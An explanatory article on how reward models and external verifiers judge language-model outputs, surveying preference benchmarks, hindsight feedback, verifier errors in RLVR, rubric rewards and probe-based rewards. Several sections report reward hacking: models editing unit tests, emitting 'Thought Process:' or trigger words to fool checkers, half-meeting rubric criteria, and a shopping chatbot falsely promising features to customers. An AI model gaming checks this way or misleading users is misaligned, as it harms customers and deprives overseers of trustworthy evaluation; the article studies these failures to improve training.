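Annotators can tell whether they like a response, but not whether the model is honest. How much we can learn about usefulness from their preferences depends on what "useful" means. Suppose a user named Maria asks for a cover letter of at most 150 words that doesn't name her current employer.

| Sense of "useful" | For Maria's letter | What a preference label can show |
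|---|---|---|
| It does what she asked | It has 150 words or fewer and leaves out the employer | Only what the annotator checks |
| It reads well | It is clear and pleasant to read | The annotator's impression, directly |
| It suits her | It sounds like her | Her taste, if she is the annotator |
| It leads to a good outcome | She gets an interview | The annotator's guess |

If Maria compares two letters herself, her choice is direct evidence of which one she finds clearer and more like her. A paid annotator who knows nothing about her can only judge by their own taste. Neither is likely to count the words, and neither knows what the recruiter will think.

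### Instructions that a program can check

The leading reward model on RewardBench 2 scored 98.4 on spotting responses that answer a slightly different question, but only 66.3 on judging whether responses follow precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". In both cases, the worse responses fail to do what the user asked.

Suppose a user forbids the letter u and asks why people eat oranges. One response is "Oranges are high in vitamin C, which helps skin heal." Another is "Oranges are a good source of vitamin C, which helps your skin heal." The second breaks the rule twice, in "source" and "your". A one-line program would catch both, but an annotator who doesn't search for the letter might choose the second response because it sounds a little more natural.

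Reward models have further difficulties with such rules. A language model receives text as tokens, which often cover a whole word, so it must have learned how "source" is spelled to know that the word contains a u. A standard reward model also computes its score in one pass, so it can't spell out the words or keep a written count. Finally, a reward model can learn to reward politeness in response to almost any prompt, but it should penalize the letter u only when a user has forbidden it. The benchmark scores don't show how much each of these difficulties matters.

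### Creative writing without obvious errors

For most creative writing, no program can check which of two pieces is better. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can pick the better piece. It introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses in eight genres. Twenty language models wrote five responses to each prompt. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or clear failures to follow the prompt.

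Eleven annotators, each with eight hours of training, then scored responses from 0 to 3. A 2 meant competent but predictable, and a 3 meant creative enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same response, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't very different.

They tested four standard reward models, three reward models that write out their reasoning before judging (the RM-R1 series), and 14 general language models used as judges.

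| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward models, average of four | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| LLM judges, average of 14 | 55.5% | 52.0% |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek version, 7 billion parameters | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek version, 14 billion parameters | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1, Qwen2.5 version, 7 billion parameters | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The four standard reward models average 52.7% accuracy across both languages. However, one was built to score mathematics, and its English results are identical to another model's in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Without the mathematics model and the other model's English score, the average rises to 54.9%, which is still close to guessing. But the best of the four got 62.6% of the English pairs right, far too many to be luck.

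Ying and colleagues attribute the success of the RM-R1 models to reasoning, but something else, perhaps its backbone or its training, must account for much of the Qwen2.5 version's lead over the other 7-billion-parameter version. Both versions reason, yet they are 25 points apart in English. Among the LLM judges, reasoning ability had almost no correlation with accuracy, and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, got 48.1% of the English pairs right.

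The researchers also stress how much accuracy varied between genres. On Chinese poetry, one standard reward model scored 18.2% and another scored 81.8%. Nearly all the scores for that genre are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that it contains only 11 pairs and that 18.2% is two out of 11. A model guessing at random would score that low or lower about 3% of the time, and the results cover 21 models, eight genres and two languages, so a few such scores would be expected. The results for English scriptwriting are harder to explain by chance. Although the genre has only about 23 pairs, 13 of the 14 LLM judges agreed with the annotators less than half the time. The judges seem to have similar preferences in scripts, which differ from the annotators' preferences.

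### A limit of the data or of the models

The score of 81.8% shows that these annotators' preferences are largely predictable from the text, so a reward model that scores 52% on the same pairs is missing patterns that the text contains. A single score might still be able to represent good writing, because nobody in the study trained a standard reward model on pairs like these. The four standard models tested were trained on other data, in which an error or a difference in length often separates the preferred response from the rejected one. Someone would have to train both kinds of reward model on the same creative pairs to separate the effect of the data from that of the model's design.

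The pairs may not be as closely matched as the researchers intended. The lengths of the chosen English responses varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones, and the scoring guide allowed a 1 for a response in the wrong language. But any such differences would probably make the pairs easier to judge, so they don't explain the low scores.

A more serious question is whose preferences the benchmark represents. Only four people scored the English responses, under instructions to rank originality above competent predictability. Maria may well want a competent, predictable cover letter. If ordinary annotators share her preference, a reward model trained on their choices could predict those choices well and still score poorly on the benchmark.

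### Taste, and what repetition does to it

Readers also disagree about single phrases. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) studied the phrase "rather than" in research papers about language technology. The phrase was about seven times as common in 2026 papers as in 2019 ones, and recent GPT models used it even more often. Two of the researchers read 652 examples from 2026 papers, mixed with older examples and with all sources hidden, and marked the ones that annoyed them.

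One reader marked 11.5% of the 2026 examples as annoying and the other marked 8.3%. Of the 54 that annoyed the second reader, 13 (24%) also annoyed the first. This is about twice what chance would produce, so the readers shared some but not most of their taste. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only two readers, and both expected the newer examples to be more annoying.

Annotators of preference data seem to like the phrase "rather than". With length held constant, responses containing it had 37% higher odds of being chosen in HelpSteer2 and 24% higher odds in HelpSteer3, both human-labeled datasets. The researchers also tested four Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models on sentences from the papers, comparing each original with a version that replaced the "rather than" clause with a clause of the same length that drew no contrast. Each model scored the original higher in 67% to 71%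 of cases. For three of the four models, the "rather than" clause raised the score more in examples that annoyed the first reader than in examples that reader accepted. The second reader's labels showed no such pattern.

Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that preference pairs don't capture irritation that builds up through repetition, because an annotator who reads two short responses never experiences it. A phrase can make one response look careful but irritate someone who sees it on every page. If each use has an 11.5% chance of annoying a reader, a paper with six uses, the median for 2026, has a 52% chance of containing at least one annoying use.

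Some evidence suggests that preference training doesn't cause the habit. The Tülu 3 preference labels slightly favour the phrase, but the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model used it no more often after preference training than before. The models that use the phrase heavily are commercial, and their training data aren't public.

A reward model that predicted the average reader's preferences perfectly would still serve some users badly. For example, a model that always writes bullet points fails the minority of Community Alignment's annotators who prefer paragraphs, and collecting more votes of the same kind won't fix this. To suit a particular user, a model needs some information about them, such as their earlier choices or a sample of their writing.

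### Feedback before and after the outcome

Maria's own choice can't show whether her letter will get her an interview. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when a model learns from feedback given after the outcome is known. In their simulated shop, a customer with a requirement, such as an 8K television, asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see a table of the products' features, but the customer can't. They scored each outcome as follows:

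- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid

In one study, researchers trained shopping chatbots on two kinds of preference data. For immediate feedback, a judge compared two conversations as soon as the customer had decided what to do. For hindsight feedback, the judge first learned whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. A conversation in which the chatbot falsely promises 8K resolution can win under immediate feedback but is likely to lose under hindsight feedback. In one example, none of the three televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two did, while the one trained on hindsight feedback correctly said that none did.

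During training, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model served as both the customer and the judge. The researchers then tested the chatbots on 200 people, who each questioned a chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Afterward, buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

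| Result | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome was known | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On average, customers of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback would have been better off buying nothing, but they were as satisfied as the other group until they learned the outcome. For that chatbot, first ratings did not correlate significantly with outcome scores, so collecting more first ratings would hardly have helped a developer notice the problem.

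Because a language model supplied the training preferences, the study doesn't measure what human labels would have taught the chatbots. But people's first ratings were nearly identical, which suggests they wouldn't have penalized the false claims either. The test used only ten shopping scenarios, and the chatbot's answers were written in advance.

Developers usually can't wait for real consequences, so Liang and colleagues propose simulating them. The simulation can leave out the conversation, so a persuasive false claim can't make the simulated outcome look better. They argue that this removes the incentive to mislead even if the simulation is imperfect. The simulation still has to model the relevant consequences. In the shop, a single fact from a table determines whether the customer has bought the right thing, but no such table exists for Maria, because whether she gets an interview depends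 on the recruiter and the other applicants.

### Comparing finished professional work

Experienced professionals can often predict a response's consequences better than ordinary annotators. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, experts compared deliverables from their own occupation, such as spreadsheets and slide decks. The tasks covered 44 occupations and would take an expert seven hours on average. The experts weren't told whether a model or a person had produced each deliverable, but some may have guessed, because models have recognisable styles and Grok occasionally named itself.

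With over an hour for each comparison, the experts did notice missed instructions, which were the most common reason Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lost to a human professional. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. A prompt telling it to check its work for correctness and look over its pages removed the squares and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Better formatting may explain only part of the gain, since the correctness checks could also have helped.

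Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original 2025 GDPval results, winning or tying against the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for its later model, GPT-6 Astra.

Pairs of experts agreed on 71% of the original comparisons, and an automatic grader trained to imitate them agreed with an expert on 66%. These figures understate the gap in accuracy between the grader and an expert. Suppose each comparison has one right answer and everyone's errors are independent. Two experts who are each right 82% of the time will then agree 71% of the time, and a grader that agrees with them 66% of the time must be right about 75% of the time. If some of the experts' disagreement is a matter of taste, however, some comparisons have no single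 right answer.

LLM judges can agree with each other at least as often as experts do. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three small commercial models judged GDPval deliverables, and each pair agreed on 72% to 77% of verdicts, compared with 71% for the experts. The comparison is rough because the models had a scoring guide for each task and judged different deliverables from the experts. The models may also share mistakes, which would raise their agreement without making them more accurate.

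### Ranking against checking

Experts can also judge responses against written requirements. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 professionals wrote 413 questions about business decisions in Europe, based on cases from their own experience. The person who wrote each question also wrote a checklist of five to ten things a good answer should include. Two experts marked every response on each checklist item, scored it from 1 to 5 on five qualities such as reasoning and communication, and ranked all the responses by preference.

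A response "solved" a question if it met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 on the five qualities. Claude Fable 5 solved 56.9% of the questions, the most of any model, and GPT-5.5 solved 51.3%. For 33 questions, the author also wrote an answer. These expert answers had a solve rate of 92.4% and ranked above every model's response 74% of the time.

GPT-5.5's result on EuroExec looks much worse than its 84.9% on GDPval, but the two tests differ in ways that affect the scores. EuroExec required question writers to revise their questions until a smaller model met no more than 60% of the checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average, so the questions are deliberately hard for language models. The models also had no tools or files. The experts who wrote the answers also wrote the checklists, which gave their answers an advantage in the checklist scores. The rankings are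 better evidence that the experts' answers were superior, although the evaluators had the checklists when they ranked the responses.

The evaluators agreed more when they used checklists than when they ranked responses directly. For two evaluators' orderings of the same responses, Kendall's tau was 0.34 for direct rankings, 0.35 for the scores on the five qualities and 0.43 for the checklists. If there were no ties, two evaluators would put 67% of pairs in the same order when ranking directly and about 72% when using checklists. The gain is modest, perhaps because evaluators still had to decide whether an answer partly met a requirement. An evaluator's ranking matched their own quality scores (0.77) much more closely than it matched the other evaluator's ranking (0.34), so a lot of the ranking was particular to that person.

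Arnal and colleagues also had a DeepSeek model do the whole assessment. Its rankings agreed with those of individual experts more than the experts' rankings agreed with each other (a Kendall's tau of 0.47 compared with 0.34). The researchers dismiss this as an artifact, because the model scored the best responses higher and the worst ones lower than people did. But Kendall's tau depends only on order, so exaggerating the gaps can't raise it. A likelier explanation is that the model's rankings were less affected by individual taste and momentary lapses. If so, the model would predict the average expert's preferences reasonably well but a particular expert's poorly.

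Neither benchmark tracked what happened when somebody used the work. EuroExec's checklists may still reflect some knowledge of how such work turns out, because the people who wrote them had dealt with similar cases. For example, a checklist might require a plan for a staffing decision in Germany to include consulting the works council, which represents the employees. An annotator who has never handled such a decision could easily prefer a shorter plan that omits this step.

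## How to tell when a quality needs an external verifier or reference

Checklists, web searches and test runs cost money and require someone who knows what to check, so developers want to know in advance which qualities they can leave to ordinary preference labels. Five tests help answer this for a given quality, group of annotators and type of prompt.

| Test | Input | Result | Sign that the quality needs an outside check |
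|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planted errors | Pairs that are identical except for an inserted error | How often annotators choose the sound response | Close to 50% |
| 2. Crossed pairs | Sound and flawed responses, each in a polished and a plain version | The same, for each combination | Below 50% when only the flawed response is polished |
| 3. Relabelling | Ordinary pairs, with more time, sources or expertise | How many choices flip | Many flips, and better agreement afterwards |
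| 4. Backbone comparison | Pairs with gold labels | Accuracy of the trained reward model and of its untrained backbone | The reward model does no better than the backbone |
| 5. Best-of-N | Many responses per prompt, with an independent check of quality | True quality of the top-scoring response as N grows | Quality stalls or falls while the score rises |

### The tests on an invented example

Suppose a developer is building an assistant for home canning and wants its instructions to be safe. Tested guides list a method and a time for each food, which the developer can use as gold labels. The numbers in this example are invented.

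For the planted errors, the developer copies 200 sound answers and changes the method or the time in each copy. The developer doesn't tell annotators about the changes, because they would then look harder than usual. Annotators choose the sound answer over the changed copy 60% of the time. The two answers have the same style, so annotators who miss the error pick the sound one half the time. The chance of noticing the error, d, is therefore 2 × 60% − 100% = 20%. With only 200 pairs, d could plausibly be from 6% to 34%.

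For the crossed pairs, the developer has each answer written in two styles.

| Sound answer | Flawed answer | Sound answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Polished | Plain | 76% |
| Same style as the flawed one | Same style as the sound one | 60% |
| Plain | Polished | 44% |

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices gives safety a weight of about 0.5 and polish a weight of about 0.7. A reward model trained on such labels would score a polished dangerous answer above a plain safe one. In the labelling model, the figures correspond to s = 0.7, so d must exceed 29% for most labels to be right.

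Planted errors may not resemble real ones, so the developer has new annotators relabel ordinary training pairs. Each annotator is randomly assigned either the original instructions or a tested guide and 20 minutes per pair. The group without the guide is a control, because labels change anyway when a different person supplies them. The new labels differ from the original ones on 40% of pairs with the guide and 25% without it. Two annotators agree with each other on 90% of pairs with the guide and 75% without it. The original annotators evidently missed something that a source can settle. If the guide had changed many labels without improving agreement, the annotators would probably have been weighing qualities differently, and the developer would need a written policy more than a verifier.

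In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) relabelled real cases in a similar way, but without a control group. Three annotators judged whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer, and two senior reviewers together re-examined every case on which the three disagreed. Labelling the 1,019 recorded runs took about 800 hours. The researchers also made a hard set of 284 runs, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed. On this set, the best of 27 LLM judges was right less than 70% of the time, and the average was 52%. A developer can therefore use disagreement between annotators to find cases where an LLM judge is also likely to fail.

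The backbone comparison shows what the reward model learned from the labels and what the backbone already represented. Before reward training, the backbone has no reward score, but the developer can prompt it to choose the better response, or keep it frozen and fit a new last layer to a few hundred gold labels. Suppose the prompted backbone picks the safe answer in 68% of new gold pairs, the backbone with the fitted layer in 80%, and the reward model trained on the annotators' labels in only 58%. The backbone represents much of the difference between safe and dangerous methods, but the reward model learned to score something else from the preference labels.

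| Backbone's accuracy | Reward model's accuracy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The labels taught the quality |
| High | High | The backbone represented it, and the labels favoured it |
| High | Low | The labels taught a shortcut |
| Low | Low | Neither the backbone nor the labels contain enough information |

Finally, the developer draws 256 answers to each prompt and compares the top-scoring ones with the guide. Scores are in standard deviations above the average answer.

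| N | Reward score | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 74% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 75% |
| 64 | 2.4 | 71% |
| 256 | 2.8 | 64% |

A developer who looked only at the score would choose N = 256 and get more dangerous answers than with no selection. Reinforcement learning can move a model further from its starting point than best-of-256 does, so even a curve still rising at N = 256 doesn't guarantee that training will be safe.

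The developer can repeat the check during training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from another model family grades the same responses as the training judge every 20 steps. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that some independent check is necessary because developers generally can't tell from the rewards observed during training alone that a verifier is accepting wrong responses. They propose auditing some of the responses for correctness and using the results to correct the training.

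With results like these, the developer should check methods and times against the tested guides but could still use the annotators' labels to judge how clear the instructions are.

### Adding search and code execution to a judge

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (July 2025), Findeis, Weers and colleagues ran a test with planted errors. GPT-4o-mini wrote two answers of five or eight sentences to each of 100 factual questions. The researchers then changed one to three names, numbers or dates in one answer and corrected any obvious mistakes in the other. In a pair about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, one answer gives the tower eight storeys and the other nine.

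Three non-expert annotators judged every pair. They called 18% of the comparisons ties and chose the sound answer in 76.8% of the rest, so 63% of all judgements were right and 19% were wrong. If annotators who missed an error were equally likely to choose either answer, 19 of those 63 percentage points were lucky guesses, and annotators noticed an error about 44% of the time. In the labelling model, 44% is roughly the minimum detection rate for useful labels when style strongly favours the flawed answer (s = 0.9).

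Findeis and colleagues tested whether outside tools help LLM judges with such pairs. In their system, a language model first decides which tools suit the responses. The search tool splits an answer into claims, rewrites each to make sense on its own, and looks it up. Other tools run code or check calculations. A language model then reads the results and chooses a response. The table gives results for GPT-4o with two prompts, a simple one that asks for the better text and a detailed one that also has the judge write its own answer for comparison.

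| Pairs | Prompt | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | Simple | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | Detailed | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming | Detailed | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH, a mathematics test | Simple | 75.4% | 92.8% |
| RewardMATH, a mathematics test | Detailed | 87.9% | 92.6% |

On the factual answers, the better prompt gained 15 points without search, nearly as much as search added to the simple prompt. GPT-4o had apparently learned many of the facts in training and used them once it had to write its own answer. A better prompt would probably help less with recent or obscure facts.

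Running code made a much larger difference. Each of the 310 programming pairs contained a correct solution from the dataset and a failed attempt by GPT-4. Without tools, the judges chose the correct program in 26% to 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing, possibly because they favoured the style of a related model. On easier programming problems, where GPT-4-type judges were already right more than 97% of the time, the tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points.

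The results for mathematics were mixed. On 116 school problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the judges with tools were right only about 56% of the time, and judges with the detailed prompt and no tools did better. Tools also didn't help much when GPT-4o had access to them but no set procedure for using them.

The tool also has to fit the quality. Findeis and colleagues examined 30 of the system's mistakes on pairs outside these subjects and found that it had chosen an unsuitable tool in nine. Sometimes it fact-checked the responses to a request that called for a refusal, then chose the more accurate response instead of the refusal. All these judges used models from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the gains may be different with current models.

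### Errors that slow training and errors that ruin it

Developers can use an outside check to correct preference labels or to supply the reward directly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program or another model checks each response, usually giving 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of how such checks go wrong.

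A correct response earns an average reward of 1 − FN, where FN is the share of correct responses that the checker rejects. An incorrect one earns FP, the share of incorrect responses that it accepts. The difference,

J = 1 − FP − FN

measures how strongly the reward favours correct responses. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J was 0.90. An LLM verifier rejected 16.2% and accepted 33.6%, so J was 0.50.

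If errors are random, training mostly slows down as J shrinks. When researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Some models tolerate fewer errors, and a Llama model's training collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed.

Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more harmful than other errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker for arithmetic problems accepted any response containing the word "python". The model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause a comparable drop. A low overall error rate therefore doesn't make a checker reliable enough for training if the model can find and repeat one of the errors.

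### What each outside check certifies

| Check | What a pass certifies | What it misses | How training can exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | The final answer matches the key | Invalid reasoning, right answers in another form | Answers that pass without solving the problem |
| Unit tests | The program works on the tested inputs | Failures on other inputs | Code that handles only the tests, or changes them |
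| Proof checker | Every step follows | Whether the formal statement is the intended one | Statements that are too easy to prove |
| Search | A source supports the claim | Omissions, mistakes in the source | Padding with easy true claims |
| Reference answer | The response agrees with a known good one | Good answers that differ, mistakes in the reference | Phrases that lead an LLM judge to accept anything |
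| Expert rubric | The response meets the listed criteria | Anything that isn't listed | Mentioning each item without getting it right |
| Internal features | The model's activations resemble those for good responses | Errors that the activations don't reveal | Wording that changes the activations but not the truth |

Exact-answer checkers seldom accept wrong mathematical answers, but they often reject correct ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, they accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics and only 35% to 58% in general science, where answers vary more in form. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of answers, all equivalent to the reference. Models can also learn to pass a checker without doing the task. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks in a logic benchmark, listing the label for each example instead of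 finding the required general rule.

Unit tests tend to err in the other direction, by accepting wrong programs. In an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an attacking program found a wrong repair that passed the tests in 28.5% of the sampled tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that such errors are systematic, because the same wrong program passes every time. Even so, Gupta and Joshi report that leaky tests for short Python problems inflated the training reward without changing accuracy elsewhere, so the models didn't learn to exploit them. A model that can edit the tests is more dangerous. One small model did so in 99.9% of its attempts and ended up solving only 1.2% of the problems.

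Proof checkers such as Lean avoid nearly all of this, but people still have to write the statement correctly. An audit of five formal benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, including statements with no real content and statements that can't be proved.

Searching is the most natural way to check facts, but it is slow and expensive. A search-based reward also has to penalize omissions, or a model can score well by making only safe claims.

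A judge with a reference answer can recognise a correct response without solving the problem. But the reference may be wrong. About 11% of the original solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, were incorrect. An LLM judge can also get the comparison wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that approved a response consisting only of a colon. In one training run, 94% of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. Some newer methods drop the judge and reward a model based on the probability it assigns to the reference answer, but they give too little credit to correct paraphrases.

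### Rubrics as rewards

For open-ended questions, developers can write a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses a language model to write a rubric for each question from a reference answer and label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a common pitfall. An LLM judge checks the response against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets.

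Experts can also supply the standards. Goldfarb and colleagues built LLM judges to apply the experts' written standards to news answers. Their judge had an F1 score of 0.86 against the experts' consensus on whether an answer was neutral. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one measure. On source quality, the judge did better than current language models without the standards. Goldfarb and colleagues' company sells such evaluations, so an independent test would be more convincing.

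*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a problem with rubrics that add up points, where meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one. Suppose a canning rubric gives 5 points for the right method and 1 point each for five easier items, such as listing the equipment. An answer that recommends the wrong method but includes all five easy items scores 5 out of 10, the same as an answer that gives only the right method.

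In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubric rewards stay reliable during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) applying the rubrics. Three leading models from different companies then graded the same responses.

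With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply, but the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. In medicine, all three panel members rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% later on. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was accepting a response that met only one part of a two-part criterion. Both judges made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

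*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training on rubrics is robust to a judge's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi's distinction between scattered and consistent mistakes may explain much of the disagreement. A judge that makes scattered mistakes may be good enough, but one that reliably accepts half-met criteria can teach the model to half-meet them. A developer can't tell from an average error rate which kind of judge it has.

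### Rewards read from a model's own features

In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, February 2026), researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire tried to get the benefit of a search-based check without running a search each time. Language models' activations often contain information about whether a claim is true, even when their answers don't show it. The researchers trained probes to read this information and used the probes' output as a reward.

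The starting model, Gemma 3 12B, wrote long answers to factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the claims and used web search to mark them as supported or hallucinated. One probe learned to find claims in Gemma's activations, and another learned to estimate whether each one was hallucinated. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma was prompted to keep, retract or correct it. Gemini also graded examples of these responses, and two more probes learned to predict its grades, one for retractions and one for corrections.

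During reinforcement learning, the reward was the relevant probe's score multiplied by a score for legibility and a score for staying on topic. The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training couldn't raise its reward just by changing its own activations.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but most of this didn't come from the model writing more accurate first drafts.

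| Source of the reduction | Share of original hallucinations |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less | 10% |
| Corrections inserted in the text make the rest of the answer more accurate | 35% |
| Corrections and retractions fix the flagged claims | 13% |

The untrained model with the same probes and inserted corrections already achieved a reduction of about 31%. The system caught only 56% of hallucinations and handled 42% of those badly.

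Prasad and colleagues also ran a version of the best-of-N test on the original model. The share of flagged claims that the model successfully corrected or retracted kept rising as N rose to 256. At N = 256, selection by the probes beat selection by Gemma's own written grades by nearly 15 percentage points. The probes apparently recovered information from the activations that was missing from the written grades.

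Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with the probes, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with search. The probes still depend on the more expensive check because they were trained on Gemini's labels, and they can repeat its mistakes. Gemini also graded the final results, although the researchers audited some of its work by hand. More training might also lead a model to write claims that the probes wrongly accept.

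The study also included an ordinary preference comparison, in which Gemini judged 1,000 pairs of answers from the original and trained models, without inserted corrections, on criteria that included accuracy. It chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. A developer relying on these preferences would hardly have noticed the modest 10% drop in hallucinations.

### Combining verifiers and preferences

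Developers can use verifiers and preferences at different stages of training. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports gains from each of three stages: example answers, then preference pairs, then verifiable rewards. DeepSeek-R1, the model that popularised reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), followed a different order. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), its developers started with verifiable rewards and used example answers and preferences in the final stages to improve its language.

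A verifier's score and a preference model's score can also be combined into one reward, but the formula can change which answer gets the higher reward. For example, a correct but plain answer might get 1 from the verifier and 0.3 from the preference model, while a wrong but polished one gets 0 and 0.9.

| Formula | Correct, plain | Wrong, polished |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × verifier + preference | 0.8 | 0.9 |
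| Verifier × preference | 0.3 | 0 |

If the preference score is added to the verifier's score, polish can outweigh a mistake. Multiplying the scores prevents this, because preferences then matter only among answers that pass. But if every answer to a hard question fails, they all get zero, even if some are nearly correct and others are nonsense. Popular training methods compare each response's reward with the average for the same prompt, so the model learns nothing from a group with identical rewards.

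The product also depends on a pass being reliable, but many checks are better at finding faults than at certifying quality. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) is about such checks. For example, a program can reject any recipe that uses boiling-water canning for green beans, but a recipe that passes may still give too short a time for the pressure canner. It makes sense to use such a check only to reject answers, and to judge the rest by other means.

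Different parts of one request can also be checked in different ways. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) mentions VerIF, a system that checks some instructions with code and others with a language model. For Maria's cover letter, code could count the words and search for her employer's name, while a language model or a preference model could judge the tone.

Preference data can also help developers write the checks. *C2* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics, using ordinary preference labels to identify which rubrics help. A second model judges whether each rubric is helpful or misleading and ignores the misleading ones. This can make the reasons behind people's choices more explicit, but it can't add facts that neither the annotators nor the models had.

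Some developers no longer train a separate preference model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using rules and tests where they work, and rubrics for everything else. The language model itself judges responses against the rubrics and gets better at judging through the same training. The team says this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, but its description of the method includes no comparison with a conventional reward model.

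### Whether verifiers narrow quality to what they can check

Some people object that relying on verifiers produces a model that is good only at what is easy to verify, and there is some evidence for this. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) credits essentially all of its gains to larger, more varied and more verifiable training tasks, which gives developers a reason to focus on such tasks. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, advises making a task verifiable if at all possible, and acknowledges that most of its own tasks were chosen partly because they could be checked.

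The clearest evidence comes from Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison of the original medical model with the one trained with the stronger judge. The panel of leading models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it compared the responses without them. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

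The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalized mistakes or unwanted content. Longer answers met more criteria but also contained more false claims. Physicians wrote the rubrics in HealthBench, and about 76% of their weight also rewards inclusion, so the imbalance isn't limited to automatically written rubrics. The link between the weights and the damage is a correlation, and nobody in the study retrained the model with rebalanced rubrics.

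This is a good argument against making a checklist the whole reward, but a weaker one for relying on preferences to judge accuracy. Preferences are also narrow, because annotators reward what they notice in a few minutes, which in the canning example includes polish but seldom the wrong method. A better verifier also reduced the damage in medicine, where overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one.

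A comparison of whole responses, without a rubric, exposed the problem. The judges were language models, but people could make the same comparison. The canning developer could regularly show cooks two answers that both passed the safety check, one from before training and one from after, and ask which they would rather follow. If the newer answers start to lose, the check has probably begun to crowd out something the cooks value.
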